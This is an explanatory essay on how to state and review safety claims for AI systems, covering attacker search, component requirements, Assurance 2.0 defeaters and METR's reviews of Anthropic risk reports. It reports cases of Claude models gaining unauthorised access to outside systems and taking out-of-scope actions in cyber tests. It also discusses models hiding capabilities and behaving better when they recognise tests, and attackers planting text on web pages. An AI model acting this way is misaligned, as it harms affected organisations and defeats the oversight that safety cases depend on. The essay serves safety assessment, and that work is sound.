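| Safe under small departures from the intended use | A lower bound on the distance to failure | Real use stays within that distance, and the units reflect changes that matter | "Safe in deployment" |
| Failure rate below a stated level in a stated use | An upper limit on the failure rate, from independent draws from that use | Future use resembles the sample, and the judge recognises failures | "The same rate holds for every group of users" |
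| No failure anywhere in the space | A proof or an exhaustive test that covers the whole space | The space includes every condition that will occur | "We searched and found nothing, so there is nothing" |
| Safe against someone searching for failures | Attacks by skilled testers with stated time, tools and access | Real attackers are no more capable than the testers | "99.99% safe, so attackers will almost never succeed" |
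| Still safe if capability or use grows | A measured margin and a forecast of growth | Growth is slow enough to notice before the margin runs out | "The next model is safe too" |
| System X is more robust than system Y | Results for both systems under the same conditions | The ranking survives other reasonable reference cases and sampling distributions | "X is safe" |

A developer can prevent most of these misreadings by writing the conditions into the claim. Instead of "Assistant A is robust", which could mean almost anything in the table, the developer can write "Assistant A meets its safety requirement in every conversation of length 6 or less, and the software ends conversations at that length." This claim has only one meaning, so a reviewer knows what to check.

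The claim that no failure exists anywhere is the most fragile, because a single failure refutes it and it needs a complete list of conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. An evaluator working from the intended set-up would have left internet access off the list of conditions.

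Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that set. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. That result supports a claim about the recorded transcripts, to the extent that the search could detect incidents, but not a claim about set-ups nobody has tried.

Comparative claims need the least evidence and establish the least. By either measure, an assistant that fails above a length of 6 is more robust than one that fails above a length of 5, but neither is fit for research tasks that run to a length of 8.

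### Who chooses the conditions

Ordinary users don't choose their requests in order to make the system fail. Attackers do, so a safe share says little about them.

Suppose an assistant has a safe share of 99.99%, so one random attempt in 10,000 causes a failure. An attacker who tries conditions at random has a 63% chance of finding a failure within 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 30,000. A script making one attempt per second would make 30,000 attempts in under nine hours. An attacker who learns from near misses needs fewer attempts, and can then repeat or publish whatever worked.

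Limiting the number of attempts helps if the limit holds. If the developer blocks an account after 50 attempts, an attacker with one account has a 0.5% chance of success, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts gets 50,000 attempts and a 99.3% chance. The safety claim then depends on how well the developer detects linked accounts, which robustness tests of the model cannot measure.

A large distance to failure protects against an attacker only if something prevents the attacker from going that far. Different people may also control different variables. The user might decide how long a conversation runs, while an attacker who plants text on a web page can only add untrusted text, say up to 2 units. The evaluator should then sample the variable users control and search over the one the attacker controls.

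Under uniform sampling, such an attacker raises Assistant B's failure rate from 2% to 3%, because the added text can push conversations of length 3 to 4 that start with less than 1 unit into B's failure rectangle. Assistant A's failure rate stays at 40%, because its failures don't depend on text.

Engineers in older industries make claims about attackers testable by stating how strong an attack the system must withstand. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the "design basis events" of nuclear engineering, which are justified worst cases such as the largest credible tsunami. A "design basis threat" is the equivalent for attackers. For an AI assistant, it might be a skilled team with 40 hours, every published attack method and no access to the model's internal parameters. In the safety case, the developer then claims protection up to that level and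 explains separately how it would detect and recover from stronger attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that events can vary along many dimensions, and that a list with adequate coverage may be hard to write for AI.

When an evaluator chooses the test conditions, the result describes those conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

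If the runs were independent, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate is 10% to 36%. This interval applies to the same kind of test with the same settings, and doesn't predict the rate for ordinary users with safeguards on. It is still enough to refute any claim that the model never exceeds its instructions.

### From a system target to a component requirement

A claim about a failure rate needs a stated level, and developers often choose a round number. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, instead derives one from a target for the whole system. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera takes pictures, and a neural network looks for the sign in each one. The derivation has five steps:

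1. **Set the system target.** A faulty warning counts as a minor hazard because the pilots are also watching for signs. Aviation guidance allows a minor hazard a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour.
2. **Divide the target among the parts.** An analysis of how component failures combine gives missed signs a budget of 4 in 10,000 flights. An average flight meets two such signs, so Pai halves the budget to 2 in 10,000.
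3. **Describe how the component decides.** It looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.
4. **Solve for the network's miss rate.** If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of missing it altogether is Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(12−i), with i running from 7 to 12. Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. The result stays within the budget as long as p is no higher than about 12.4%.
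5. **Leave a margin and set the number of tests.** Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10%. The gap to 12.4% is 2.4 points, and Pai allows half of it, 1.2 points, for sampling error. Keeping the error within that limit with 99.9% confidence takes 26,393 independent images.

At a miss rate of exactly 10% per image, the component would miss about one sign in 20,000, a quarter of what its budget allows. The number of images is conservative because the formula used to calculate it works for any distribution. Pai notes that a normal approximation would require fewer images. With that method, about 6,800 would be enough.

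A network that misses one image in ten can meet such a strict target only if its misses are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. Consecutive images look alike, and the network always gives the same answer to the same image. Suppose it misses 10% of signs in all 12 images and never misses the rest. It still meets the limit of 10% per image, but the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the rate it is allowed.

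Pai therefore uses the independence assumption only to set the requirements and says developers must verify those requirements with realistic image sequences. Testing the component as a whole takes more data. By the 3/n rule, showing that it misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 requires about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign, or 180,000 images, with no misses.

The derivation covers missed signs but not false alarms, and it leaves robustness for later work. Pai suggests reserving part of the tolerated failure rate for failures caused by disturbed or abnormal inputs. A safe share is a rate, so it fits into such a budget directly, but a distance fits only once someone estimates how often conditions go beyond it. If one approach in 10,000 meets fog thicker than the tests covered, and the developer assumes that the component always fails there, those failures use up half the budget.

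Pai derives the required rate from the system target, whereas the cell method calculates a measured rate from test results weighted by use. A developer can do both and check that the measured rate is below the required one.

The same reasoning applies to an AI assistant with a guard, a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect. Suppose the target is fewer than one harmful action in 100,000 conversations, and the guard stops 99% of the assistant's harmful attempts. The assistant can then make a harmful attempt in up to one conversation in 1,000 and still meet the target. About 3,000 conversations without a harmful attempt are enough to show that it stays within this limit, compared with 300,000 for the original target.

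The developer must also show that the guard stops 99% of the attempts this assistant actually makes, including those an attacker has designed to fool both programs. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against simply assuming that two components fail independently. They still recommend guards, because checking an action can be much simpler than choosing one.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not have the information for this calculation. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) studied a fictional robotics company that wants a frontier model to write its code. They found that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, but that frontier developers don't currently provide one.

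### Doubts about a claim in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety arguments and looking for their weaknesses. Each step of the argument should normally be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Any assumption the step relies on becomes a separate claim, called a side-claim.

The method separates what a test measured from what the developer wants to conclude. Suppose Assistant A passes all 300 tests drawn at random from last month's conversations. The measured claim is that A would have failed in fewer than 1% of last month's conversations, with 95% confidence. The useful claim is that it will fail in fewer than 1% of next month's. Moving from the first claim to the second requires a side-claim that people will use the assistant in much the same way.

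A doubt about any part of the argument is a "defeater". A reviewer of this argument could raise several:

- Customers will soon connect the assistant to email, which nobody could do last month.
- The AI judge may have missed some failures.
- The developer may have run earlier batches and reported only the clean one.
- The assistant may have recognised the tests and behaved better than usual.

The developer has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk. Testing the judge on confirmed failures could resolve the doubt about missed failures. More tests drawn from last month's conversations can't resolve the doubt about email, so the developer must either run new tests or limit the claim to assistants without email. Refuted defeaters can stay in the safety case so that later reviewers don't raise them again.

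Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change the judgement. Few arguments about language models will meet that standard soon. Bloomfield and Rushby write that random testing, red-teaming (having people try to make the system misbehave) and similar methods give very low confidence when nobody understands in detail how the system works.

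How safe a system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment are separate questions. In the claim "we are 95% confident that fewer than 1% of conversations fail", the 1% describes safety and the 95% describes confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can trade one for the other, since a weaker claim may earn more confidence.

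One paper applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole, confidence in each component had to be about 99.3%. If it were 95% for each, the product would be only 70%.

A 95% statistical interval therefore cannot give 95% confidence in a safety claim unless everything else in the argument is certain. If the interval is one of seven equally doubtful components, it needs a confidence level of 99.3% for the argument as a whole to reach 95%. Showing a failure rate below 1% would then take 494 clean tests instead of 299. More tests may not improve the other six components, such as the side-claim about next month's use.

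Multiplying the figures assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. They found the individual probabilities hard to estimate, but concluded that trying was still useful because it improved the safety case. They recommend that people outside the company help search for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

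### What York researchers find missing

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare research on frontier AI safety cases with practice in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. They object that frontier cases mostly begin after development, when the developer argues that a model is safe because tests did not find dangerous behaviour. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests without a crash are only one part of the safety argument.

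They also find claims that rest directly on evidence, with no argument in between. One published template puts test results immediately below the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Putting a safe share directly below "safe to deploy" would likewise omit the argument for why the tested conditions represent deployment.

Another complaint is that some frontier safety cases consider only hazards (possible sources of harm) that could lead to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that level. The answer determines which cases count as failures, so it changes both the distance from the reference case to the nearest failure and the share of the space that is safe.

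Other industries have standards that developers can use to derive safety requirements for a particular system, as Pai does with the aviation guidance, but frontier AI has no equivalent yet.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that frontier safety cases assess a model's capabilities in isolation from any specific deployment environment. Without a specified environment, an evaluator has little basis for choosing a reference case or a sampling distribution.

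The critique also has limits. Feakins and colleagues mostly examine research papers and templates, some of which do discuss development. Their alternative is a worked diagram based on published research, not a safety case for a real model. They also expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for frontier AI.

Aviation's record supports examining the requirements first. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the software met its requirements. They attribute the accidents to the requirements themselves, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the design did not deal with the failure of a single sensor. Similarly, a precise estimate of the safe share is no help if the evaluator has defined failure wrongly or left out the conditions that cause it.

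### Margin and coverage in METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that the company's models cause catastrophic harm because they are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Its core argument has eight claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Two others are that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that the expected harm from misalignment confined to certain contexts is low.

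METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training preventing harm.

That is mainly a margin claim, which says that the models are some distance short of being able to cause a catastrophe. A coverage claim would be that the models behave well in nearly all the conditions they meet. The margin claim has the advantage of ruling out a catastrophe under any conditions, however badly the models behave, but it will stop being true as models become more capable.

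A capability margin is hard to measure for the same reason as a distance to failure. When a model succeeds at a task, testers learn that it can do at least that much, which puts an upper limit on the remaining margin. To show that a margin exists, they need tasks that the model fails even with the best help they can give it. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, 2026) reports a preliminary evaluation on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, which could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

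Anthropic had a similar problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning the models scored too well for the tests to measure how much more they could do.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. But if the safety margin were measured as the distance to that threshold, there might have been none left.

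A claim of limited capability also depends on coverage, because it must hold for every prompt, tool and budget that someone might use to get more out of the model. A model that hides its abilities would make the margin look larger than it is. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly with scale, either of which would shrink the margin. It also acknowledges that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than expected, which would be a gap in coverage.

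Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so the coverage evidence could not replace the margin once it ran out. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they tested the argument but did not measure the margin independently. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, but made no redactions.

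Anyone who claims a safety margin should state what would use it up. Suppose danger begins at 10 on some capability scale, tests show that the current model is no higher than 7, and a typical new release adds 1. The margin covers two more releases at that pace, but a single release that adds 3 would use it all. The margin in the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, as well as gains from additional training.

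A safety case can also define which future models its claim covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic report that extended its conclusion about two models to later ones within a specified scope. A reviewer can then check whether a new model falls inside that scope.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. **Claim.** Does the safety case say which system, which use and which period the claim covers? Would a reader who saw only the headline figure draw a stronger conclusion?
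2. **Failures.** Does the definition of failure come from an analysis of possible harms, or from whatever the test could easily score?
3. **Missing conditions.** Which conditions did the evaluator leave out, and what prevents them from occurring? Has anyone checked that the test environment matched its description?
4. **Control.** Who sets each variable in deployment: the developer, ordinary users or an attacker?
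5. **Distance.** Is the figure a lower bound or only the nearest failure found? Does it hold from several reference cases, including one that the reviewer chose?
6. **Share.** Where did the sampling distribution come from, how many of the tests were independent, and how many failures does the judge miss? Does the safety case report every batch?
7. **Attackers.** What time, tools and access did the testers have, and when did they run the tests? Do the limits on attempts work against someone with many accounts?
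8. **Growth.** Did the tests put an upper bound on capability? What increase in capability or change in use would end the claim, and who is watching for it?
9. **Components.** Does each component's requirement follow from the system target? If the calculation assumes independent failures, what happens to the result when they occur together?
10. **Comparisons.** Does the ranking hold under both measures? If not, which one fits the decision at hand?
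11. **Doubts.** Which doubts remain, who accepted them as residual risks, and did anyone outside the company look for more?
12. **Withdrawal.** What observation would make the developer withdraw the claim, and how soon would the developer learn of it?
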